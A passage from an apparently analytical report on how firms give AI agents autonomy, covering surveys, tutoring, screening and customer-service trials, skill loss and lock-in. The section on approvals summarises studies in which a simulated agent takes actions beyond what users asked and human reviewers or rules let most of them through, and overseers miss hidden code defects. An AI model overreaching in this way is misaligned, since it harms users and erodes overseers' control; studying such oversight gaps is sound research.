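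The results conflict less than they seem to. A company that lets one agent approve refunds would count towards EY's 41 per cent but not towards the 10 per cent that TCS found, because TCS asked about several functions or business areas. The Vanson Bourne figures include chatbots and ordinary process automation, which have long worked without anyone approving each step. All four surveys also relied on the beliefs of managers, who don't always know which permissions an agent has.

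Differences within each survey are more useful than differences between the surveys. In the EY survey, about a fifth of organisations let agents start payments. The respondents include governments and companies in many industries, so their differences may come partly from the work they do. A hospital, for example, has more reason than an online shop to keep a person in charge of an agent.

VentureBeat's poll is the only one of these to show a change over a few weeks. In July 2026, 75 per cent of respondents whose organisations deploy agents said they already let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to allow it within a year. By August that share had fallen to 56 per cent, while the share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20 to 42 per cent.

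Only about 118 of the 140 August respondents worked where agents were in use, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way on the 56 per cent. The respondents also chose to take part, and different people answered in July and August. Plumb notes that more of the August group had the final say over buying AI, but the figure also fell among those buyers, from 88 to 61 per cent.

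The 56 per cent combines 32 per cent who already allowed unreviewed changes with 24 per cent who were working towards it. Managers can drop a plan more easily than they can withdraw a permission that people already rely on, so part of the fall may come from dropped plans. They had reasons for doubt, as 61 per cent of those whose organisations test AI before release had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

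### What users allow in practice

A company's policy can differ from what its staff do. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which can observe how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. In the longest sessions, users let the agent run for more than forty minutes. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps than beginners but interrupted the agent more often. In Feng and colleagues' terms for levels of autonomy, they had moved from approving towards observing.

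Users who still approve each step almost never refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the approval rate at 97 per cent. Most of the requests were probably harmless, as Anthropic says, but users may also have stopped reading them. Anthropic has now made "auto mode", in which the agent works without asking the user about every action, the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, though customers can change the setting. Anthropic reports that auto mode did as well as or better than manual review on every measure it tested, but the company also gains when customers use the agent more.

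Users at business customers that adopted auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more code changes. Keen teams probably switch first and might have produced more anyway. But if auto mode caused even half of the difference, a software company that insists on approving every step is giving up output that its rivals are getting.

Few companies come close to Anthropic in their use of AI agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 its agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Its non-technical staff would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an early case of the shortage of checking time that Catalini and colleagues predicted.

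### Do managers feel they have to?

In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87 per cent of managers agreed that AI projects need faster authorisation if their company is to stay competitive. But 91 per cent of those same managers wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. People readily agree with both statements when asked about them separately, so their priorities are more informative. Forty-five per cent put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26 per cent put deploying AI as quickly as possible among theirs.

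Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46 per cent reported problems with security, privacy or compliance, and 25 per cent had lost track of what their AI could see or do. Without the same figures for slower companies, it is unclear how much speed contributed to these problems.

Some of the push to adopt AI comes from staff. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, while only 18 per cent of firms used it in a business function. Some workers used it in firms that had never formally adopted it. A middle manager at a Canadian healthcare company told the Vanson Bourne researchers that they had uploaded company information to an AI app, knowing it was less secure than the main systems. Staff may therefore use AI even in an organisation that decides against it, without the contracts and records that would come with a deliberate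 purchase.

Anthropic's interviews describe some employers automating work from the top and others letting staff experiment. An employer who orders staff to use an agent has made a choice, even if the staff feel that it simply happened to them.

Managers can feel competitive pressure before rivals have gained any advantage. In the four-country survey, nine in ten executives said AI had not yet affected their own productivity, so few firms can have had a large cost advantage from it at the start of 2026. Managers who hurried to adopt it then were mostly responding to gains they expected rivals to make. Agents have improved since, and those expectations may prove right.

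### Lasting freedom or an early stage?

These differences may arise because firms are free to use agents in different ways for a long time, or because they are moving in the same direction at different speeds, as factories did with electricity.

Several facts favour the second explanation. The share of American firms using AI rose in a year from about 17 to 25 per cent, and large firms are well ahead of small ones, which is common early in the spread of a technology. Some caution also looks temporary. EY found that 54 per cent of organisations with monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33 per cent of other organisations. If firms hold back because they lack controls, they will probably allow more once they have them. Delays caused by governance, risk or compliance also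 usually end, and 75 per cent of the 1,667 executives in an IBM survey reported such delays to AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026).

Firms have not always adopted AI as fast as they expected to, however. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares firms' plans with what they did six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 per cent. By late 2025 their forecasts were close, with just over 20 per cent expecting to use AI and just over 21 per cent using it. This is weak evidence that firms have a choice. If competition were forcing firms to adopt AI against their wishes, more of them should have adopted it than had planned to, but managers who foresaw the pressure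 would have included it in their plans. VentureBeat's August poll is also weak evidence, but it suggests that managers can become more cautious while use keeps growing.

How far firms differ may depend on the decision. Nearly all large firms could end up using agents but still disagree about whether an agent may refuse a claim. Answers to the Census Bureau's main question would then show almost complete convergence, but not the remaining differences.

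To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same firms doing the same work. Suppose that 20 of 100 home insurers now let an agent pay claims of up to $2,000 without approval. If 95 do so in 2031 and the other five are losing customers, the differences in 2026 were a stage in adoption. If 55 do so and the other 45 are about as profitable, insurers had a choice. Researchers would also need to count the insurers that closed or were sold in the meantime. Otherwise, if only 60 insurers survived and all of them let agents pay claims, researchers might conclude that managers had changed their minds, when competition had removed the insurers whose managers hadn't.

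They would also need to know what happened just before each insurer loosened its rules. An insurer that loosens them after its own agent has worked well for a year is choosing freely, but one that does so a month after its closest rival cut prices may not be. The Census Bureau could ask about agents' permissions in its existing survey, but the survey follows each business for only a year, too short a time to see which insurers survive.

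## Does the way an AI system is set up change its results?

One of the four tests of choice is whether the choice changed the result. Some insurers let an agent pay claims and others let it only advise, but if customers and staff fare the same either way, the choice matters little. Surveys can't settle this, because firms that set up their agents differently also differ in size, customers and skill. Experiments can, if researchers give similar people the same AI and vary only the set-up, but few have done exactly that. Most trials compare people using AI under one set-up with people using no AI, so they can show that the set-up worked but not whether another would have worked better or worse.

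### One negotiator in three roles

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain over coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth different amounts to different players, so everyone could gain from the right swaps. Players took turns to propose a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or refused. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. The same Google model provided all three kinds, and players could choose not to use it on any turn.

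- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A delegate chose and made the move, and the player couldn't stop it.

In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI obtained about 54 per cent of the greatest gain their chips allowed. Groups with access to the delegate obtained 8.4 percentage points more, those with the coach 2.6 more and those with the adviser 0.6 more. But when researchers test three roles at once, one can easily look good by luck, and after a correction for this the delegate's result is no longer statistically significant. The groups without AI also came from a separate experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI. The delegate probably helped, but the evidence is only suggestive.

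Players liked the adviser best. When asked which they would use again, 44 per cent chose it and 19 per cent chose the delegate. Zhu and colleagues argue that people who kept control did not fully follow good advice. About 29 per cent of the adviser's users changed the offer it suggested, more often lowering it than raising it. About 70 per cent of the coach's users kept their own draft after reading its comments.

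Their figures only partly fit this explanation. Trades that began with the adviser's help were about as numerous as the delegate's and created about as much value (3.2 against 3.3 per trade). The difference between the games came mostly from trades that people proposed by hand, which were worth 3.1 in the delegate games and 2.7 in the adviser games.

Players who had a delegate but never used it to make an offer did better than those who used it. On average, they gained 0.218 of the possible maximum, compared with 0.201 for the delegate's users and 0.179 for players in groups without AI. One explanation is that the delegates' offers were good for everyone in the group. But the adviser's offers were just as good, and people who ignored the adviser gained nothing from playing beside its users. Zhu and colleagues therefore suspect that the better bargainers preferred to bargain for themselves.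 Since players chose whether to use the delegate, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The rules may also have favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds for each offer and the model took more than ten seconds to respond, which left them less time to think about its advice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites other experiments in which agents that a person could steer did better than agents working alone. Those agents did tasks such as using websites, where they still made mistakes that a person could see. In the chip game the model was already better than the average player, so a person had less to add. A claims handler who rewrites an agent's offer may be making it worse, or may know something about the customer that the agent doesn't.

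### Hints or answers

Pupils, unlike negotiators, must be able to solve similar problems later without help. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how a chatbot's design affects this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since the experiment. It involved nearly 1,000 secondary school pupils in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton. While practising mathematics, one group used a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, another used a version with material from teachers that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

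KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on a later test that they took without AI. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems than those without AI and scored about the same on the test. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch".

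So whether pupils were harmed depended on the set-up, although even the better set-up produced no gain on the test. The two chatbots differed in more than one way, so the experiment can't show how much of the protection came from withholding answers and how much from the teachers' material. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have wrongly concluded that both chatbots worked.

Restricting a tutor doesn't always help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a text to study for an exam that paid them for good results. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than students with only the text, a gain that would lift a student from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. Those who could use the tutor from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations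 higher than those who first had to read on their own. Adults with money at stake may be less tempted to let a chatbot do the work. The restriction was also different, because it controlled when students could ask for help and not what kind they got.

The way practice is organised around an AI tutor can also matter. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics practice in which pupils aimed for three correct answers in a row, in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. This rule alone did not improve scores on a later test. The most encouraging scores on that test came from combining the rule with the AI tutor, though those gains were only marginally significant.

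### Why the tutor trials of 2026 disagree

Larger trials in 2026 had very different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes lessons in Sierra Leone in which the teacher introduced a topic, put pupils in pairs to work on it with Google's Gemini, and then led a class discussion. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints, in daily sessions for Tennessee pupils who were behind in mathematics. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Liu and colleagues studied a tutor built into courses at an American university. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers science and mathematics classes whose instructors designed their own AI tools.

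| Trial | Who took part | Who directed the AI's use | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms | Teachers, after a day's training | +0.26 standard deviations in eight weeks |
| Tennessee | Pupils in 18 middle schools over two years | Mostly the pupil, who could ask for hints | +0.06 to 0.08 a year |
| One US university | Students of 30 instructors | The course included a tutor | −0.37 in final grades |
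| 19 institutions | 7,200 students in 55 classes | The instructor, who designed the tool | Positive |

If scores follow the usual bell curve, these effects would move a student in the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile in Sierra Leone, the 53rd in Tennessee and the 36th at the university.

The table does not prove that teachers make the difference, although Google and Fab AI call the teachers' contribution essential. Nearly all the Tennessee pupils tried their AI tutor, but the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 per cent of the exercises in which they made a mistake. The pupils' gains were about what researchers would expect from the same practice software without AI.

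But each trial compared AI with ordinary teaching, not teacher-led AI with AI that pupils used by themselves, and the trials differed in many other ways. Pupils in Sierra Leone have few qualified teachers, so an AI tutor may add more there. Pupils in the Tennessee comparison group already used other mathematics software. In Google's trial, pupils who started out stronger gained more, while Oreopoulos and Low studied only pupils who were behind. The trials used different AI models, and a final grade doesn't measure the same thing as a standard test.

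The Sierra Leone figure is also uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from almost zero (0.03) to nearly half a standard deviation. Of the 1,763 pupils who enrolled, the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, lists 1,637 at the final test and 1,423 in the panel with complete data. Google helped run the trial of its own product, although an outside firm wrote and administered the tests.

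The two university trials are the best pair to compare, and the one in which instructors designed the AI had the better result. This is consistent with the idea that people who know a class will set up a tool better than a supplier can, but it doesn't prove it, because the courses, students and tools also differed.

### Deciding who checks what

In medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm, the main question about set-up is how doctors should divide their attention. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, The Lancet) reports the full results of a Swedish breast screening trial that tested one answer on about 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.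 Radiologists still decided whom to call back.

Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common, a difference that could be due to chance. According to ecancer (2026), interim results had shown a 44 per cent cut in the radiologists' reading work, or about 1,120 readings per 1,000 scans instead of 2,000. The trial tested the sorting and the marking together and had no group in which AI decided alone, so it shows that this division of labour worked better than the old one, but not that it is the best.

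An insurer could divide its checking the same way. If software picked out the 15 riskiest of the 200 claims a hurried handler signs in a day, the handler could spend 24 minutes on each and still have two hours for the other 185. This would help only if the software were good at spotting risky claims, and the Swedish trial doesn't show whether it would be.

A Utah pilot that began in October 2026 reduces physician checks in stages. Nolla Health's AI can issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

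The pilot doesn't compare this schedule with another, but arithmetic shows how likely each stage is to reveal serious mistakes, assuming the physician notices every one. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there is a 37 per cent chance that it makes none with the first 100 patients, but under a 1 per cent chance that it makes none with the first 500. If it makes one with one patient in 1,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that it makes none with the first 500. These thresholds could be reasonable for acne creams, where mistakes are mostly mild and reversible, and much too low for a drug that can kill.

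### Do approvals catch an agent's mistakes?

People who approve an agent's actions often miss the bad ones, and the way a system asks for approval makes a difference. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people with no professional software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions involving, for example, email and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

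One group approved or refused every action. A second group had another AI model review the actions. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules protected people least. In the study, about 60 per cent of the overreaching actions went ahead under the rules, compared with roughly 46 per cent under the AI reviewer and 40 per cent when people decided on each action themselves.

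The rules failed mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set. They then said yes when the system asked, approving 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Yan sees a gap between stating a preference and committing to it, but "ask" was a sensible choice in this experiment. Three of the four categories mixed actions that the user needed with actions that went too far, so "never" would have stopped necessary work and "allow" would have let everything through. An insurer could avoid this by replacing a single rule about payments with narrower ones, such as letting its agent pay a claim under $500 when the invoice matches the photographs.

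It is unclear why people approved more overreach when they had set the rules themselves. They may have felt protected already, or the prompts may have looked different enough to affect their decisions. Yan compared the three designs as wholes, so the experiment can't separate these possible causes.

Expert users miss things too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and looked at the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught many more defects on some than on others. An insurer that records how many files its handlers open, or how sure they feel, would therefore learn little about whether they are catching errors. It could find out by slipping known mistakes into the claims and counting how many the handlers catch.

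Researchers know less about real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most studies of human oversight are either conceptual or use artificial tasks under controlled conditions, as both of these experiments did.

### When the agent talks to the customer

The Chinese company Alibaba ran a larger experiment on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 customer service chats by 647 workers. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent, which handled standard problems while they answered other customers. They could take over a chat at any time, and an algorithm also handed them chats that seemed to be going wrong. The other workers handled every chat themselves.

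Chats of the type the agent could handle became about 15 per cent shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. These averages combine chats that went very differently. The table compares each kind of chat with similar ones that people handled from the start, with lengths converted from the study's logarithmic scale.

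| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Rating | Customers who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm handed over a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | No change | No change |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | −0.52 | Down 3 points, possibly by chance |
| Algorithm handed over a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | −0.93 | Up 6 points |
| Agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | −0.86 | No change |

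Workers took over nearly two-thirds of the chats, so the 2024 agent needed a lot of help. Wang and colleagues conclude that timing is crucial, because workers who stepped in early did less badly than those who took over once the customer was angry. Workers who received frustrated customers from the algorithm also sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. But the way a chat went wrong wasn't random. Some customers were probably harder to please from the start, and matching on the customer's history can't fully correct for that.

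The pay scheme may have made things worse. Workers' pay depended partly on quality for chats that only people could handle, but Wang and colleagues describe pay for the agent's type of chat as based only on the number of chats, whoever did the work. A worker with several chats open therefore had little financial reason to spend time soothing a customer whom the agent had annoyed. Alibaba could change the pay scheme without changing the AI, though nobody tested whether that would help.

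Supervising the agent improved the workers' service in their other chats. Their ratings on those chats rose by 0.09 points, and they switched away from them less often. Because those chats made up 94 per cent of the total, the small gain roughly made up for the agent's bad ratings. Wang and colleagues discuss giving supervision to specialists, who might step in sooner but would lose this benefit and might forget how to do the rest of the job. The experiment tested only workers who did both.

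*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of AI in the other form, which Alibaba ran on the same site a few months earlier. The company gave about half of 5,940 new workers an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Workers could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and they used it in about a fifth of chats. Those with access identified problems 8 per cent faster, finished chats 1 per cent sooner and received ratings 0.04 points higher. Customers were as likely as before to return with the same problem.

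Ratings rose slightly when workers sent replies written by the AI and fell considerably when an agent replied to customers itself. The systems, workers and types of chat were different, so this isn't a clean test of the two setups, but it is unusual to see one company try both in the same year. Weaker workers gained most from the assistant, while ratings fell among the top fifth and more of their customers got in touch again. Ni and colleagues found that these top workers spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant, which suggests that it interrupted a routine that worked well. Alibaba could have offered the assistant only to workers who benefited.

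Giving AI the easy cases has a similarly uneven effect. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes an experiment in which a company randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales staff, some directly and some after a chatbot had dealt with them. The work became more efficient overall, but less skilled staff took longer over their tasks because the chatbot had filtered out uninterested customers and left them the difficult ones. An insurer that automates burst-pipe claims should expect its newest handlers to struggle for the same reason, and a target based on the old average number of claims a day would penalise them.

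### Jobs, cost and staying power

Nobody has shown that a better set-up changes how many people employers need overall. The closest evidence comes from *Mapping AI into Production*, an INSEAD working paper on 515 fast-growing start-ups. Researchers told some of the start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44 per cent more uses for AI, completed 12 per cent more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest, with the largest gains among the most successful tenth. Their demand for labour didn't change.

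That result is encouraging for the start-ups' own staff, but it also means that these firms brought in far more revenue without needing more people. If they took customers from older companies, jobs may have disappeared there, which the experiment didn't measure. The experiment also tested the effect of advice about set-up and didn't compare different set-ups. Similarly, the Swedish trial shows that a clinic needs fewer readings, but it can't show whether hospitals will employ fewer radiologists or have them do other work.

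Some of the better set-ups were inexpensive enough for organisations to keep using them under competition. The Swedish method found more cancers with less work, so a hospital has no financial reason to go back. The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per pupil a year, compared with several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring, though its effect was also much smaller. Narrow permission rules require little beyond the time spent writing them. In Yan's experiment, the broader rules took so long to set that they did not reliably save time overall, but with an agent that takes thousands of actions, they would soon save more time than they took to set.

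Other set-ups are harder to afford. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils in Britain, 17 expert tutors supervised an AI tutor. The pupils it taught then applied their knowledge better than those taught by human tutors alone. A school that copied this would still have to pay for tutors. At Alibaba, the agent working alone finished a chat in about half the time a person took, and customers were no more likely to return, though they rated it lower. A firm that competes on price may accept the lower ratings, while one whose customers can easily leave may lose money because of them.

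Little is known about how long a good set-up lasts, because the Alibaba experiments ran for 17 days and four weeks, and the Sierra Leone trial for about two months. The history of machine tools suggests that cost alone won't determine whether a set-up lasts, since Ford took programming away from its machinists even though their method had been much cheaper in a trial. Alibaba extended each system to all its workers the day after its experiment ended, long before the researchers published their findings about frustrated customers and top performers.

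A supplier may also change a set-up that the deployer had not decided to change. During the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy, which makes Khanmigo, changed the tutor so that it opened by itself instead of waiting for a pupil to click. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model during the trial, and pupils used the newer one for the last three weeks.

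## Can a firm go back after handing work to agents?

A firm that sets up its agents badly can correct the mistake only if somebody still knows how to do the work and the firm can leave its supplier. Hughes's idea of momentum describes the general tendency for such options to shrink as a system grows. Economists use the narrower term lock-in when switching away from a past choice costs more than staying with it, even if another choice would have been better.

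### How a worse product can win

The standard example is the typewriter keyboard, which Paul David wrote about in 1985. The QWERTY layout dates from the 1870s, when its designers were trying to stop the type bars from jamming. Later machines jammed less, but by then typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout that was supposed to be faster. David cited US Navy tests suggesting that retraining a typist on it paid for itself within ten days of work, but hardly anyone switched.

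The economist Brian Arthur gave the argument a mathematical form in 1989. It depends on increasing returns, meaning that a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose product A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 for every ten people who already have it, while product B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten.

| People who already have the product | Value of A to the next buyer | Value of B to the next buyer |
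|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that, because B has no users and is still worth 4. After 100 sales, the next buyer gets 20 from A. If the same 100 people had bought B, the next buyer would get 34 from it, but no buyer can bring that about alone.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that economists had rarely, if ever, proved a harmful case of lock-in. The Navy's tests of Dvorak's keyboard were poorly controlled, and Dvorak seems to have been involved. In a 1956 government test, typists who retrained on his layout did no better than QWERTY typists who got extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a better product is worth much more, somebody can profit by getting people to switch. In the example, B's maker could give the next 54 buyers discounts totalling about 435, after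 which people would choose B without one. It is also reasonable to stay with a slightly worse product because switching is expensive, since that expense is a real cost.

Their criticism applies strongly to a single firm. An insurer that wants to be able to stop using its claims agent doesn't have to persuade thousands of typists and offices. It pays for the precaution and gets the benefit itself. But it can still get stuck if its staff lose their skills without anyone noticing, if it stops training new people, or if its instructions and data become tailored to one supplier.

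### When people stop doing the work

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and doctors used it for some patients but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients.

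The 19 doctors were very experienced, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. But the study wasn't randomised, and it didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. Advanced adenomas were equally common in both groups. The groups also differed in other ways. By Zhou's figures, the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference makes the fall harder to explain away. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, this one.

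A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

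| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After allowing for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well at the end as at the start. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp at the end were between 24 per cent lower and 12 per cent higher than before. In the Polish study the odds fell by 31 per cent. The Norwegian trial therefore makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely, though it used a different measure from the Polish study and can't exclude a smaller loss.

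Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the study measured them, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may last only as long as people rely on the tool. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that a three-year Japanese study also found no decline, although the study team included developers of the AI system.

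In all three studies the doctors still did the whole examination, with or without AI. An agent that does the whole job gives people less practice, so an older case is a closer comparison. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, interviewed staff at a Finnish firm that had used software to do its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. In 2015 the firm dropped the software to simplify its computer systems. Its accountants had relied on the software for seven years, according to *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later paper on the same firm. After the change, experienced accountants found that they no longer knew how to do the calculations by hand, which nobody had noticed while the software worked. They relearned the work slowly by doing it, with a high risk of mistakes for which accountants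 in Finland can be legally responsible.

Some skills fade faster than others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that pilots mostly keep their ability to fly by hand but get worse at following what is happening, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. A person who reviews an agent's work needs the same abilities. The paper also cites reviews of more than a hundred classroom studies, in which schoolchildren who used calculators got better at mathematics. Losing a skill does little harm if the tool always works and nobody needs the skill for anything else, but claims agents don't meet that condition yet.

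Newer research on AI that writes code or solves problems mostly concerns learning. *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites a controlled study in which developers who used AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later test of understanding than those who did the same tasks without it. Those who delegated everything did worst. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people with AI solved more problems than a comparison group, but solved fewer and gave up more often once they lost access to it. These single-session studies suggest that beginners may learn less with an agent, but they can't show whether a claims handler with ten years' experience would lose skill. Surveys cover longer periods but rely on opinion. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64 per cent of practitioners named loss of skill as a challenge.

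### Two models of growing dependence

Since nobody has followed users of AI agents for ten years, two papers from June 2026 use mathematics to work out what might happen. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, starts from Arthur's theory. People choose how carefully to check AI output according to how much they trust it, how many errors they notice and how tiresome checking is. Those who mainly want to produce a lot drift towards accepting everything, partly because people who check little notice few errors. The benefit of working in a particular way is

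*quality ÷ effort + r × n*

where *n* is the number of other people who work in that way and *r* is the gain from each of them. Hila adds the assumption that quality falls once too many people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

An invented example shows how this traps people. Suppose a handler's payoff is the quality of the work divided by the minutes it takes, plus 0.3 for working the same way as everyone else. Before that 0.3 is added, accepting an agent's drafts gives 3.0 (quality 90 in 30 minutes) and checking everything gives about 1.6 (quality 95 in 60 minutes), so accepting drafts is clearly better at first. If everyone accepts drafts and quality then falls to 45, each handler gets 1.5 plus 0.3, or 1.8. A handler who goes back to checking while the others don't gets 1.6, so nobody does, although all of them would get 1.9 if they went back together.

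The result depends on the formula, in which halving the effort is worth as much as doubling the quality. A customer whose claim was wrongly refused would not accept that trade, and an employer need not either. Hila expects organisations to set rules that change the payoffs, such as requirements to show where a result came from.

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models a person's skill over time, together with a "debt" of work done with AI that the person could not reproduce or check.

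1. Skill fades by a fixed share each period, and only unaided work or deliberate practice restores it.
2. Debt grows with the use of AI and also compounds, because gaps in understanding make new gaps more likely.
3. While the AI works, the debt has no visible effect. When the AI fails, output falls in proportion to the debt.
4. People judge the risk of failure from recent experience, so each quiet period leads them to rely on AI more.
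5. The true risk rises, because fewer people can catch errors.

In Meng's simulations, skill fades by 4 per cent a period, so someone who hands over all their work and never practises keeps about two-thirds of their skill after ten periods. If that person starts by expecting a 30 per cent chance of failure and lowers the estimate by a tenth after each period without a failure, the estimate falls to about 10 per cent over the same time.

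Meng chose these rates to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. The model also assumes that debt compounds faster than skill fades, so it comes close to assuming that fragility grows. Two of its predictions look doubtful. Meng expects skilled people to use AI most and eventually fall behind the less skilled, but concedes that this would not happen if AI helps weaker workers more, as it did at Alibaba and among the Norwegian doctors. Meng also expects that firms under pressure to keep up output may respond to a failure by using even more AI. But in VentureBeat's August poll, managers had become more cautious about letting agents act without approval, though the poll was small.

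### Reviewers who were never trained

A firm can lose its reviewers even if no one forgets anything. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, argues that companies that hire no junior developers now will have no senior ones in five to ten years. A developer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) called this a Catch-22, because using AI well takes experience that engineers gain by doing the work AI now does. These are arguments, not measurements, although entry-level hiring has already fallen in industries that use AI widely.

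The delay makes this kind of lock-in easy to miss. Suppose our insurer has 100 handlers experienced enough to review an agent's decisions, ten per cent of them leave each year, and training a replacement takes six years. If the insurer stops hiring beginners today, it will still have 100 reviewers in six years, because people already in training will replace those who leave. After that, the number will fall by a tenth each year. If managers notice in year eight, with 81 left, and start hiring again, the first new reviewers will be ready in year 14, when only about 43 of the old ones remain.

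The insurer could avoid the gap by hiring experienced handlers from its rivals, but only if some rivals are still training people. Agents may also improve enough to need fewer reviewers, or help beginners learn faster. An insurer that stops hiring beginners is relying on one of these happening within about six years, and it will have trouble reversing the decision if none does.

### Instructions that fit one model

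Changing supplier is a different problem from bringing people back. Over time an insurer writes detailed instructions for its agent, connects it to the policy and payment systems, and collects records in the supplier's format. Some of this may not work with another developer's model.

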